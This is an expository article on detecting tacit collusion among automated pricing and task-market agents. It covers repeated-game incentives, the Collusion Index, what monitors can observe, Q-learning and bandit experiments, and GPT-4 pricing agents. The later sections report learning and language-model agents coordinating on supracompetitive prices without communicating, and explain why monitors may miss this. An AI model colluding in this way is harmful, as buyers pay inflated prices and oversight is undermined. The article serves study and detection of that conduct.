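# Detecting Tacit Collusion among Automated Pricing and Task-Market Agents

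## What tacit collusion is and what a monitor can see

Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. Economists have long studied it in markets with a handful of firms, but it now concerns software too, because sellers increasingly let programs set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing in 2015. Programs also bid for work in task markets, where software agents offer to do a piece of work at a price and the buyer picks a bid. A monitor is anyone who watches such agents for collusion, whether a competition authority, the platform that hosts the market, or the firm that runs one of the agents.

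In explicit collusion, sellers meet or write to each other to agree on a price, and they leave evidence. Tacit collusion needs no communication. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explain that it is called collusion only because its outcome can look just like a cartel's. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, describe sellers reaching that outcome by watching and matching one another's moves. Competition law typically targets only explicit agreements. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, raises the possibility in *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026) that AI systems told to maximise profit will learn to coordinate without any human intending it.

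The line between tacit and explicit collusion is a little blurred in practice. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), a study of sellers built on language models, counts it as tacit when a seller lowers its asking price by one cent in a static market to signal that it is ready to cooperate. The sellers exchange no messages, but the price partly serves as one.

### Two agents and one task

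A small example illustrates the incentives. Two agents bid for one task per round, which costs either of them $1 to perform. Each may bid $3, $4 or $6, or decline to bid. The buyer will pay up to $6 and takes the lower bid. If the bids tie, each agent gets half the profit in expectation. An agent's expected profit in a single round is as follows.

| Own bid | Rival bids $3 | Rival bids $4 | Rival bids $6 | Rival declines |
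|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $4 | $0 | $1.50 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| $6 | $0 | $0 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the agents meet only once. Declining makes no sense, since a bid of $3 earns at least $1 whatever the rival does. The best bid is $4 against a rival at $6, and $3 against a rival at $4 or $3. Bids of $3 and $3 are therefore the only pair in which each is the best response to the other, and they give each agent a profit of $1. Economists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. (Randomising adds no further equilibrium. Against any rival that bids, an agent that bids $4 three times in four and $3 otherwise does better than one that always bids $6. Once nobody bids $6, bidding $3 always earns more than bidding $4.) The price or profit in this one-round equilibrium is the competitive benchmark. The benchmark price need not equal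 cost, and here it is $3 for a task that costs $1.

A single owner of both agents would have them bid $6, the monopoly price, which earns each agent $2.50. Two independent agents would also both earn more at that price than at the benchmark, but each has an incentive to undercut the other, because a bid of $4 against $6 wins the task outright and earns $3.

Repetition changes the calculation, because a rival can respond in the next round. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight an agent puts on profit one round later. At δ = 0.9, a dollar in the next round counts as 90 cents now. Suppose that both agents bid $6 until somebody bids anything else, and from then on bid $3 for ever. This rule is known as a grim trigger. An agent that keeps to $6 earns $2.50 in every round, worth 2.50/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that undercuts earns $3 once and $1 in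 every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to $6 is at least as good when

2.50/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 0.25.

*Triggering Inspections* gives the general form of this condition. If a is the one-time profit from undercutting, b the collusive profit and c the competitive profit, collusion holds when b/(1 − δ) ≥ a + δc/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (a − b)/(a − c). In the example, the minimum δ is 0.50/2.00.

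According to Ivaldi and colleagues, such a threat works only if the deviator loses enough from the punishment to outweigh its gain and carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's interest when the time comes. The grim trigger meets the second condition because $3 is the best reply to $3, so an agent loses nothing by retaliating. It is also harsher than necessary. If both agents bid $3 for only one round after a deviation and then return to $6, the deviator gains 50 cents now and loses $1.50 in the next round, so the high price holds whenever δ is at least one third.

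A threshold of 0.25 is low. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate R per round, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and R would have to exceed 300% before the agents preferred to undercut. The textbook case that Ivaldi and colleagues work through is less favourable to collusion, because a firm can take the entire market by undercutting slightly. It earns nothing in the price war that follows. Collusion among n firms then requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms and 2/3 for three. In the task market, an agent that wants to undercut $6 has to drop to $4, which makes undercutting much less tempting.

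Frequent interaction also makes collusion easier to sustain, because retaliation comes sooner. If the two agents met only every tenth period, each would need a discount factor of about 0.87 per period to hold the price at $6. Software that reprices every few minutes interacts very often, so impatience is unlikely to prevent it from colluding.

Retaliation also depends on noticing that a rival has undercut. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market in which each firm sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the colluders have to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, even if nobody cheated. If demand vanishes more than half the time, they cannot sustain collusion. An occasional price war in the data therefore doesn't prove that the firms are competing.

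When the condition on δ holds, collusion is possible but not guaranteed. Both agents bidding $3 in every round remains an equilibrium at any discount factor, and theory offers little basis for predicting which outcome a given pair will reach.

### How collusive is an outcome?

The usual measure is the Collusion Index, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain. It is the difference between the agents' average profit and the competitive benchmark, divided by the difference between monopoly profit and that benchmark. The index is therefore 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at monopoly profit. In the task market, two agents charging $6 score 1, while two agents charging $4 score (1.50 − 1)/(2.50 − 1), or one third.

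*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses prices in place of profits. In the example this makes no difference, since the buyer takes exactly one task at any price, but the two versions give different scores where high prices drive customers away. In the two-seller market studied in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), a price halfway between competition and monopoly scores 0.70 on the profit version, whereas it would score 0.50 on the price version. Figures from one version should therefore not be compared with figures from the other.

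Either way, the person computing the index must already know the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. That is easy in a simulation, but a monitor of a real market would first have to estimate costs and demand, and any errors in those estimates would carry over into the index.

### Why a high price is not enough

A high index means that profits are high. Calvano and colleagues, following a definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, call this collusion only if there is also a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, such a scheme must respond to departures from a prescribed path in a way that makes them unprofitable. Several other things can raise the price to the same level.

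One of them is market power, which a firm has when its best individual response to market conditions is already a high price. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, show how closely market power can resemble collusion. They trained four simulated power generators to bid in 18 versions of a small electricity market, varying demand, cost differences and whether the transmission lines could become congested. Congestion raised markups a great deal. They then examined why prices were high in three congested cases. In two, when one generator deviated, the others lowered their bids and then gradually raised them again, and the deviator lost money in the meantime. In the third, nobody retaliated and the deviator kept its gain, so they attributed the high price to the network, which shielded some generators from competition.

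Even in the two suspicious cases, the evidence for collusion was mixed. When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the agents with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit, the retaliation disappeared but the bids stayed roughly the same. So at least part of the markup did not depend on the threat of punishment.

Their markups also need careful interpretation because they are measured from the price at which every generator bids its true cost, whereas the competitive benchmark defined above is the one-round equilibrium. On a cost basis, two perfectly competitive agents bidding $3 in the task market would show a markup of 200%.

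Cost is a second source of confusion. Suppose the task really costs each agent $5. Bids of $3 and $4 now lose money, and both agents bidding $6 is the only one-round equilibrium. These bids are competitive, but they are identical to the colluding pair's. A much smaller error about cost can also mislead a monitor. At a cost of $2.50, an agent facing a rival at $6 earns $1.75 by matching and $1.50 by undercutting, so $6 can survive without any threat, though lower prices are equilibria too. A monitor who believes the cost is $1 would call this collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports the opposite failure in its experiments, where a regulator with very limited knowledge of a seller's cost may be unable to detect prices above the competitive level.

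Demand works in a similar way. If the buyer has two tasks and each agent can do only one, both agents will get work at $6 and neither has any reason to bid less. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's congested networks, markups rose with demand and when the generators' costs were more alike. A price rise during a busy week is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the monitor knows how busy the week was.

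The last source applies only to agents that learn. Such an agent may charge a high price because it has never found out that a lower one would earn more. Suppose an agent in the task market tries $4 a few times early on, while its rival is bidding $3. It earns nothing and records the bid as worthless. Later both agents drift to $6, and neither tries $4 again. Either could earn 50 cents more a round by bidding $4, and no threat keeps them at $6. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which agents with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones did. Such agents cannot be colluding in the economist's sense, so a failure to learn is the likelier explanation.

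Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, lists both learned tit-for-tat and statistical mistakes as routes to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices among agents trained by Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, survive because the agents never try the profitable deviations. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a different learning method and found that punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Where high prices lacked that support, the profitable deviations were typically worth only hundredths of a percent. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, but mistakes this small could last a long time. The buyer pays the high price in either case, but the remedies differ. Better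 exploration might correct an agent that has missed a profitable deviation, though it would do little about one that has correctly learned that rivals would retaliate.

### What the monitor has to work with

A monitor's access determines which of these explanations it can rule out. Eschenbaum and Meylahn distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, the monitor has some or all of the price trace, which is the record of the prices agents set or the bids they made. At the middle level, it can query frozen policies. A frozen policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions once learning is off, and the monitor can check which action the rule would choose in any situation, including ones that never came up. At the highest level, the monitor has the full code, the training data, and the price history.

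The gap between the lower two is large. Suppose a price trace shows both agents bidding $6 for ten thousand rounds. Two grim-trigger agents would produce this trace, but so would two stubborn agents that always bid $6, either of which a rival could exploit at will by bidding $4. The trace can't distinguish the two pairs because no agent ever deviated. A monitor with access to the policies can distinguish them by checking what an agent bids after a round in which its rival bid $4. The grim-trigger agent bids $3, while the stubborn agent still bids $6.

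A low price can mislead in the same way. Once a deviation sets off a grim trigger, the agents bid $3 forever and look perfectly competitive. Eschenbaum and Meylahn examined all 101 equilibria of a pricing game with two firms and three prices. The main outcome was the competitive price in 28 of them, but 27 of those 28 also contained a high-price state protected by a grim trigger, and play never returned to that state after a deviation.

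Policy queries also have limits. If agents remember only the previous round, the task market has 16 possible situations, and a monitor can query every one. The number grows quickly with more possible actions and longer memory. Two sellers with 15 possible prices each face 225 situations if they remember one round and 50,625 if they remember two. Sampling the situations reduces the work but may miss the responses that matter. The monitor must also check that the policy it queried is the one in use. A deployed agent may keep learning after the snapshot, randomise its bids, or react to information the monitor does not have.

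Code and training data would in principle let a monitor rerun the learning process and see how the agents arrived at their prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn doubt that this is often feasible, since the material is hard to obtain and interpret. Regulators partly decide how much access an authority gets, and they have to weigh detection against firms' interest in keeping their methods confidential. A platform is better placed than an authority for some purposes because it can see every losing bid in its own market, but it may know nothing about the agents that placed those bids.

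### Screens and their errors

Most monitoring starts with a screen, a statistical test on market data that flags cases for investigation. Idowu and colleagues report that electricity regulators already run these tests on bids and prices, looking for signs such as unusually compressed prices or several producers holding back capacity together. A flag leads to an audit, a slower and deeper examination of the case, but does not by itself establish collusion.

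Two numbers describe how well a screen works: its false-positive rate, which is the share of competitive cases it flags, and its power, which is the share of collusive cases it flags. A screen that flags every market has perfect power but is useless, so neither number means much alone.

A screen that flags any pair of agents whose average winning bid exceeds $5 will catch a pair colluding at $6, but it will also flag an honest pair whose tasks cost $5 each. Raising the cutoff generally reduces both false positives and power. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common collusion is. If 20 of 1,000 pairs collude, a screen with a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 80% flags 16 colluding pairs and 49 honest ones, so about three in four flags are wrong.

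More data does not always help, because some collusion leaves the frequency of each agent's bids unchanged. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) constructs a case in which each agent makes each bid as often as it would under competition, and only the dependence between the agents' bids changes. For example, if costs vary from task to task, two competing agents might each bid $3 half the time and $6 half the time, independently of each other. The buyer then gets at least one low bid in three rounds out of four and pays $3.75 on average. If the agents instead bid high and low together, each still bids $6 half the time, but the buyer gets a low bid in only half the rounds and pays $4.50 on average. A screen that examines one agent's bids at a time will flag these colluders exactly as often as honest agents, so its power is no higher than its false-positive rate.

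## How reinforcement-learning agents come to charge high prices

The grim-trigger agents in the task market follow a rule that somebody wrote, but pricing software can also learn its own rule through reinforcement learning. It tries prices, observes the profit and gradually favours the most profitable ones. In simulations such agents often end up charging well above the competitive benchmark, although nobody told them to cooperate or even that they had rivals. Some researchers think the agents learn to punish undercutting, and that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Others think high prices are a by-product of the learning process and can arise even among agents that cannot punish each other.

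### Q-learning in a pricing game

Most of the experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every state (a situation it might face) and a column for every action (a price it might charge). In a pricing game the state is usually the pair of prices from the previous round. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then choosing the best-looking price in every later round. After each round the agent revises a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

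new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate. As before, δ is the discount factor.

In the task market with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, suppose both agents bid $6 in the last round. If they continue, each earns $2.50 a round, so the entry for bidding $6 settles at 2.50/(1 − 0.9) = 25. Suppose the entry for bidding $4 is 20, and the agent tries that bid and earns $3. If the rival responds by bidding $3 forever, the agent can then expect $1 a round, which is worth 10. The trial is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so the entry falls from 20 to 19.2. More such trials would bring it close to 12. If the rival instead ignores the undercut, the agent can return to $6 at once, which makes the trial worth at least 3 + 0.9 × 25 = 25.50. After enough trials, the entry for $4 passes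 25 and the agent learns to undercut. The table can therefore come to reflect a rival's threat, even though the formula has no term for threats or rivals.

An agent that always chose the price with the highest entry would learn nothing about its other options. The usual remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random price with probability ε and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry. In most pricing experiments this exploration fades over time, for instance as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds and a larger β makes exploration fade faster.

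When a single agent learns in a stable environment and explores enough, the entries converge to their true values. Convergence isn't guaranteed when two agents learn side by side, because each agent keeps changing and is part of the other's environment. Entries can therefore become outdated, which is how an agent comes to reject a profitable undercut like the $4 bid in the earlier example.

### The experiment that started the field

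Earlier simulations of Q-learning agents had mostly looked at outcomes and not at the strategies behind them. Calvano and colleagues examined the strategies, and much of the later work reuses their market. Two firms sell similar products, and firm 1 sells the quantity

q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

In this logit demand formula, p is a firm's price, a is its product's quality, and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. μ measures how different the products are. When μ is close to zero, the cheaper firm takes nearly all the customers, as in the task market. At the value they used, 0.25, a firm that undercuts wins only some of the customers. Each unit costs 1 to make and both products have a quality of 2, which puts the competitive price at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.92.

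The agents chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembered one round, so each agent's table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of α and β. They normally stopped a session once neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the setting they studied most closely, an agent picked its price at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

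The average Collusion Index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all settings, and 0.85 in the one studied most closely. Yet both agents charged the same constant price in only 28% of those sessions. In the rest, they settled on two different prices or repeated a short cycle of prices, so a monitor that looks only for matching prices would miss most of them.

To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues switched exploration off and forced one agent to cut its price for one round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other agent cut its own price in the next round, for example by about 13%, from a shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. The first agent also kept its price low for a while, even though its rival's last price had been high, which suggests it had learned to expect retaliation. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds.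 The forced cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

None of the agents learned a grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a price cut permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that an agent that is still experimenting will eventually cut its price by accident, and permanent punishment would then trap both agents at low prices. A strategy that returns to high prices after a temporary punishment can last through the experimentation.

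They also removed the agents' memory and reduced their patience, both of which a threat needs. Agents without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and these scored barely above what rounding to the 15 available prices would produce. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, of which rounding alone could account for 0.12. The index rose slightly at even lower discount factors, perhaps because the discount factor also affects how quickly the agents learn. This is good evidence that memory and patience matter in this market.

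Other variations weakened collusion without removing it. The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. It was 0.76 when one firm's costs were half the other's, and between 0.70 and 0.80 when demand fluctuated at random. The result hardest to explain by threats came from a market that one firm kept entering and leaving. Punishments there were mild, and price cuts paid off in a sizable share of cases. Profits still remained far above the competitive benchmark, so at least part of the price increase must have had a cause other than deterrence.

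Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, among others who re-examined punishment in 2026, question how much of the main result depends on deterrence. Calvano and colleagues themselves report that the agents' behaviour after a deviation was very rarely optimal in every state, so even when a threat worked, a fully rational firm would seldom have carried it out exactly.

### Pricing in turn

Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) studies Q-learning when firms take turns setting prices. In models of this type, each price stays fixed for two periods, and a firm considers only its rival's current price. With 15 prices, an agent would have 15 states to learn about, compared with 225 for Calvano and colleagues' agents. Frick credits both Klein and Calvano and colleagues with showing that such algorithms can collude.

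According to *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026), Klein's explanation relies on exploration. An agent that maximized only its current-round profit would never raise its price above its best response. An agent that explores at random sometimes will, and it can discover that the higher price is more profitable if its rival raises its price too.

Agents coordinate on high prices more easily when they take turns. Suppose that one agent in the task market raises its bid from $4 to $6 and has to leave it there until its next turn. The rival sees the $6 bid before choosing its own, and the first agent sees the response before it moves again. Calvano and colleagues object to the assumption of turn-taking because commitment to a price may itself help firms to coordinate, and because real pricing software can change a price in moments. Preliminary results that Frick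 mentions suggest the same effect of turn-taking, since his neural-network agents earned higher profits and reached mutual best responses more often when they priced in turn.

### High prices without threats

One way to study how prices could rise without any threat is to use simpler agents. A bandit learner keeps a running average of the profit each action has earned. It has no states, doesn't observe its rival's price and may not know that it has a rival, so it cannot follow a strategy of punishment. Douglas and colleagues had two such learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating.

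The task market becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the agents may bid only $4 or $6. Each earns $2.50 if both bid $6 and $1.50 if both bid $4. If they differ, the low bidder earns $3 and the high bidder nothing. Let h be the share of an agent's $6 rounds in which its rival also bid $6, and l the share of its $4 rounds in which its rival also bid $4. Douglas and colleagues call these shares synchronicity. The average profit from $6 is then 2.50h, the average from $4 is 3 − 1.50l, and the agent comes to prefer $6 when

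2.50h > 3 − 1.50l.

Suppose first that the rival bids $6 in a share p of rounds, whatever this agent bids. Then h = p and l = 1 − p. The average for $6 is 2.50p and the average for $4 is 1.50 + 1.50p, which is higher by at least 50 cents for any p, so the agent will always prefer $4. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that, in any prisoner's dilemma, the low price has the higher average for both agents if their actions have zero or negative covariance.

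Positive correlation makes the high price possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both agents bid $6 half the time, their bids have to match in more than three rounds out of four, a correlation above 0.5, before $6 looks better. How often their bids match depends mainly on how the agents explore, and Douglas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learner.

Deterministic learners make no random choices. The best-known family, upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, adds a bonus to each action's average profit and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. Two agents that run the same code from the same starting state receive the same profits and make the same choices in every round. Neither ever undercuts the other, so each always earns $2.50 when they charge $6 and $1.50 when they charge $4. Such pairs always learn to prefer the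 high price. For UCB agents with a suitable exploration setting, this holds even if they break ties at random.

Learners that never stop exploring, such as ε-greedy agents with a constant ε, are at the other extreme. Once their policies settle, their random choices are independent, so the covariance vanishes and the low price prevails in the long run. The general proof requires both agents' policies to settle, and Douglas and colleagues construct a counterexample in which they don't. Firms also have little reason to choose such a learner, because it keeps wasting a fixed share of rounds on prices that have already proved bad.

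Learners that explore less over time can end up either colluding or competing. Some explore at random for a set number of rounds, then commit to the action that did better. If they explore for only one round, they end up colluding a quarter of the time, and this probability shrinks exponentially as exploration gets longer. When the exploration rate ε fades gradually, more exploration does not reliably prevent collusion. Early on, both agents mostly choose the low price and share the market, which lowers their average payoff from that price. If it falls below the average payoff they got from the high price during early exploration, both switch to the high price. Douglas and colleagues estimate that when exploration fades slowly, the other agent matches a high bid about a quarter of the time. In the task market, a $6 bid would then earn about 63 cents on average, well below the $1.50 each agent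 earns from sharing at $4, so the agents should stay competitive. They would probably collude if sharing at the low price earned them only 50 cents each.

The strongest result, that deterministic learners always collude, holds only when the agents are identical. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB agents different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games ended in collusion. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 games did. In a pricing game with a competitive price of 3 and a maximum of 10, identical UCB agents learned to charge the maximum, but adding random variation to demand generally lowered their prices below those of the explore-then-commit agents. Douglas and colleagues report that Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found a similar sensitivity to noise in an earlier pricing study with UCB agents. Real demand is noisy, so agents probably rarely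 stay perfectly synchronized outside simulations.

Related mechanisms appear in other learners. According to Douglas and colleagues, Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) use "spontaneous coupling" to mean a link that forms between reinforcement-learning agents that do not condition on each other's prices. *The Invisible Handshake*, by Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, shows that two traders can converge on collusion just by adjusting their strategies in whatever direction increases their wealth, although the setting is a financial market with a market maker and a market taker rather than two competing sellers.

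Calvano and colleagues' agents used fading exploration, and competitive profit in their market is about two-thirds of monopoly profit. By the rule of thumb above, memoryless agents should compete there, and theirs roughly did. The comparison is loose, since a Q-learner weights recent rounds more heavily than a running average does and had 15 prices to choose from. But it suggests that simple matching is not enough to produce an index of 0.85 in that market, and that memory contributes something, either through real deterrence or because a larger table has more entries to get wrong.

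### Neural-network learners

Tabular Q-learning is too slow to explain the rise in margins reported in German petrol retailing. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and often more, to settle. German petrol prices change about once an hour, and at that rate a million rounds would take 114 years. Yet Frick reports that Assad, Clark and colleagues (2023) found margins rising by almost a third over a couple of years after competing stations adopted pricing algorithms.

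Part of the reason is that it corrects one entry at a time, so learning about a price of 1.70 doesn't change its estimate for 1.71. Frick used soft actor-critic agents, which have two neural networks. One estimates the profit from any combination of past prices and a new price, and the other turns those estimates into a pricing rule. Updating the estimate for one price also adjusts the estimates for nearby prices. The agents chose from a continuous range, and training rewarded them for keeping some randomness in their prices, with less randomness when the best price was clear.

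Some runs reached high prices with effective punishments in about 50,000 rounds, which would still take nearly six years with hourly pricing. The Collusion Index averaged only about 0.30, with runs ranging from 0.10 to 0.60. Frick puts the score for uniform pricing at 0.40, so an index of 0.30 is not a sign of coordination on its own.

The finding that 36% of forced deviations lost money in Frick's experiment needs similarly careful interpretation. The share was already 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. It then fell to 29% and recovered to 36% as prices rose. A cut from a competitive price loses money because there is nothing to gain, whereas a cut from a high price loses money only if a rival retaliates. The later 36% is therefore more informative about retaliation than the earlier 41%, even though it is lower. In the runs that passed the test,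 Frick did find one round of retaliation followed by a gradual return, much as Calvano and colleagues had.

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, a method that developers use to fine-tune language models. It raised prices faster than any other method in his experiments, exceeding an index of 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds. The agents charged high prices unconditionally, so a rival could have undercut them without being punished.

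Changing how agents update their estimates can remove the high prices. Frick reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave learners enough economic knowledge to work out what every price would have earned in each round, not only the one they charged. The agents learned much faster, and prices typically fell to the competitive benchmark. An agent that knows what undercutting would have earned in the current round can't keep overlooking it, so the result fits the view that ordinary Q-learners charge high prices partly because of neglected entries. The result doesn't rule out a role for threats, because the calculation covers only the current round's profit, not the rival's later responses.

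### Agents that meet after training

All of these agents learned together, but a firm would more likely train its software privately and then release it into a market with agents it had not trained with. Calvano and colleagues tested this by rematching agents from different sessions. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each pair had learned its own convention and the new partners responded to each other's prices in ways that didn't fit. When the agents were allowed to keep learning, the index recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, to somewhat below its original level.

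That leaves open whether firms would want to deploy such agents. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat the deployment decision as a "meta-game" between firms. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning policies and grouped the policies by how well they had cooperated with their training partner and how well they did against a rival playing the best response to them. Each firm picks a group and a learning rate, and its agent then plays against one it did not train with. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither firm wants to change. They measured the outcome after 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

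When both firms had a cost of 1, collusion survived. In one equilibrium, both firms chose cooperative policies that were easy to exploit and paired them with a fast learning rate for protection, and the Collusion Index reached about 0.70. In another, firms randomised among several cooperative policies and the index was about 0.50. But when both costs were 0.8, the only equilibrium without randomising used the least cooperative group of policies. Collusion also fell when horizons were shorter or when agents started out expecting low profits, which amounts to doubting that the rival will cooperate.

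Collusion weakened most when the firms had unequal costs. With costs of 1 and 0.8, the cheaper firm did best with policies from the least cooperative group, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 with a much larger cost gap, but their agents used identical settings and trained together, whereas Luo and colleagues' firms each chose software in their own interest. Luo and colleagues' firms also knew each other's costs. They had only ten options to choose from, and the equilibria might change if there were more.

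A threat is credible if the punisher would want to carry it out. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among the trained pairs, and they suggest that collusion in practice may not depend on such threats. Credibility is a stricter standard than the forced-deviation test, which checks only whether a price cut loses money, so the finding does not contradict Calvano and colleagues' 95% figure. Luo and colleagues also tested agents built on language models, which learn differently.

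### What a monitor would see

If threats support the price, forcing one agent to cut its price should make its rival respond in the next round, and prices should then recover. A bandit learner with a frozen policy, like the stubborn agent described earlier, keeps its price whatever the rival does.

That difference is harder to see if the agent is still learning. Suppose a bandit learner in the two-price task market has bid $6 a hundred times, earning an average of $2.50, and has stopped exploring. Its average for $4 is $1.50. Its rival then starts to undercut it. Each lost round adds a zero to the average for $6, which drops below $1.50 after 67 losses, and the agent switches to $4. A monitor could mistake this for retaliation, although the agent switched only because its average for $6 fell. Calvano and colleagues' agents retaliated after one round, so the speed of the response helps distinguish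 retaliation from this kind of switch.

Prices from the learning period are another clue. Bandit learners reach high prices only if their bids moved together while they were exploring. Agents that retaliate may also show related prices at that stage, but with a lag, because each responds to the other's experiments a round later. Once exploration has faded and both prices are constant, neither pattern is visible. A monitor that starts collecting data then will measure no covariance and might wrongly conclude that Douglas and colleagues' proposition rules out collusion.

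Low early prices do not rule out later collusion under either account. Frick's agents cut their prices before raising them, and Douglas and colleagues' fading learners can collude because they competed at the start. High prices from the first day are also suspicious, because they may mean that the agents trained together. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, pairs that had trained together scored above 0.80 with little or no further adjustment, whereas agents that had not trained together had to adapt to each other. Luo and colleagues suggest using this difference to look for prior coordination between firms.

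The accounts also imply different ways to bring prices down. Barring agents from reacting to rivals' prices would stop them from using a learned threat to punish price cuts, but it would not affect bandit learners, which never see those prices. Lasting, independent randomness in each agent's choices should push two bandit learners towards the competitive price if their policies settle. Agents that punish price cuts and then forgive them might keep prices high despite this randomness, because Calvano and colleagues' agents learned to punish and forgive while their rivals were still experimenting.

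## Language-model agents in pricing and task markets

A firm can also use a language model to set prices. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained to follow instructions. Such an agent needs no practice in the market before it starts. In experiments, pairs of these agents reach high prices within a few hundred rounds without exchanging messages. The price level depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and the agents it faces.

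### How a language model sets a price

In each round, a program sends the model a prompt. The prompt usually contains the unit cost, a table of recent prices and profits, notes that the model wrote to itself in the previous round, and a goal such as maximising long-run profit. The model replies with reasoning, new notes and a price. The program charges that price and puts the new notes into the next prompt.

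The agent's notes matter because the model itself retains nothing between rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested an agent as the only seller in a market. It settled on the best price in 12 of 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model is trained on text that describes price wars before it sets its first price. In the task market, it might write in its notes, "Bid $6, but if the other agent bids less, bid $3 next time." If it follows the note, it has a punishment strategy without ever having tried a bid of $4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that firms can deploy these models without costly training in a particular market, which removes one of the practical obstacles to collusion that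 Q-learners face.

Language models are also harder to inspect than Q-learners. A monitor can read the full table of a Q-learner that remembers one round. A language model's price may depend on a hundred rounds of history and on free text, and the same prompt can produce a different price each time. A monitor can query the model, but only in a tiny share of the situations the model could face.

### Two prompts, two price levels

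Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, using the 0613 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose it because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller. They put two GPT-4 agents into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profit. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was software, and it could not send messages.

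Fish and colleagues instructed all the agents to put long-run profit first. One version of the prompt added that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They tested each version in 21 runs of 300 rounds each and measured prices and profits over the last 50 rounds.

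Both versions produced prices above the competitive benchmark. With the second prompt, the average price was about $1.69, compared with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. Average profit corresponded to a Collusion Index of about 0.55. With the first prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and total profit was close to the monopoly maximum. If prices changed once an hour, 300 rounds would take less than two weeks.

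The agents already knew, without the reminder, that lower prices would increase sales. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor would sell more, those given either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. This is a problem for regulators because neither prompt mentions collusion, and a firm could easily choose the more harmful one in good faith.

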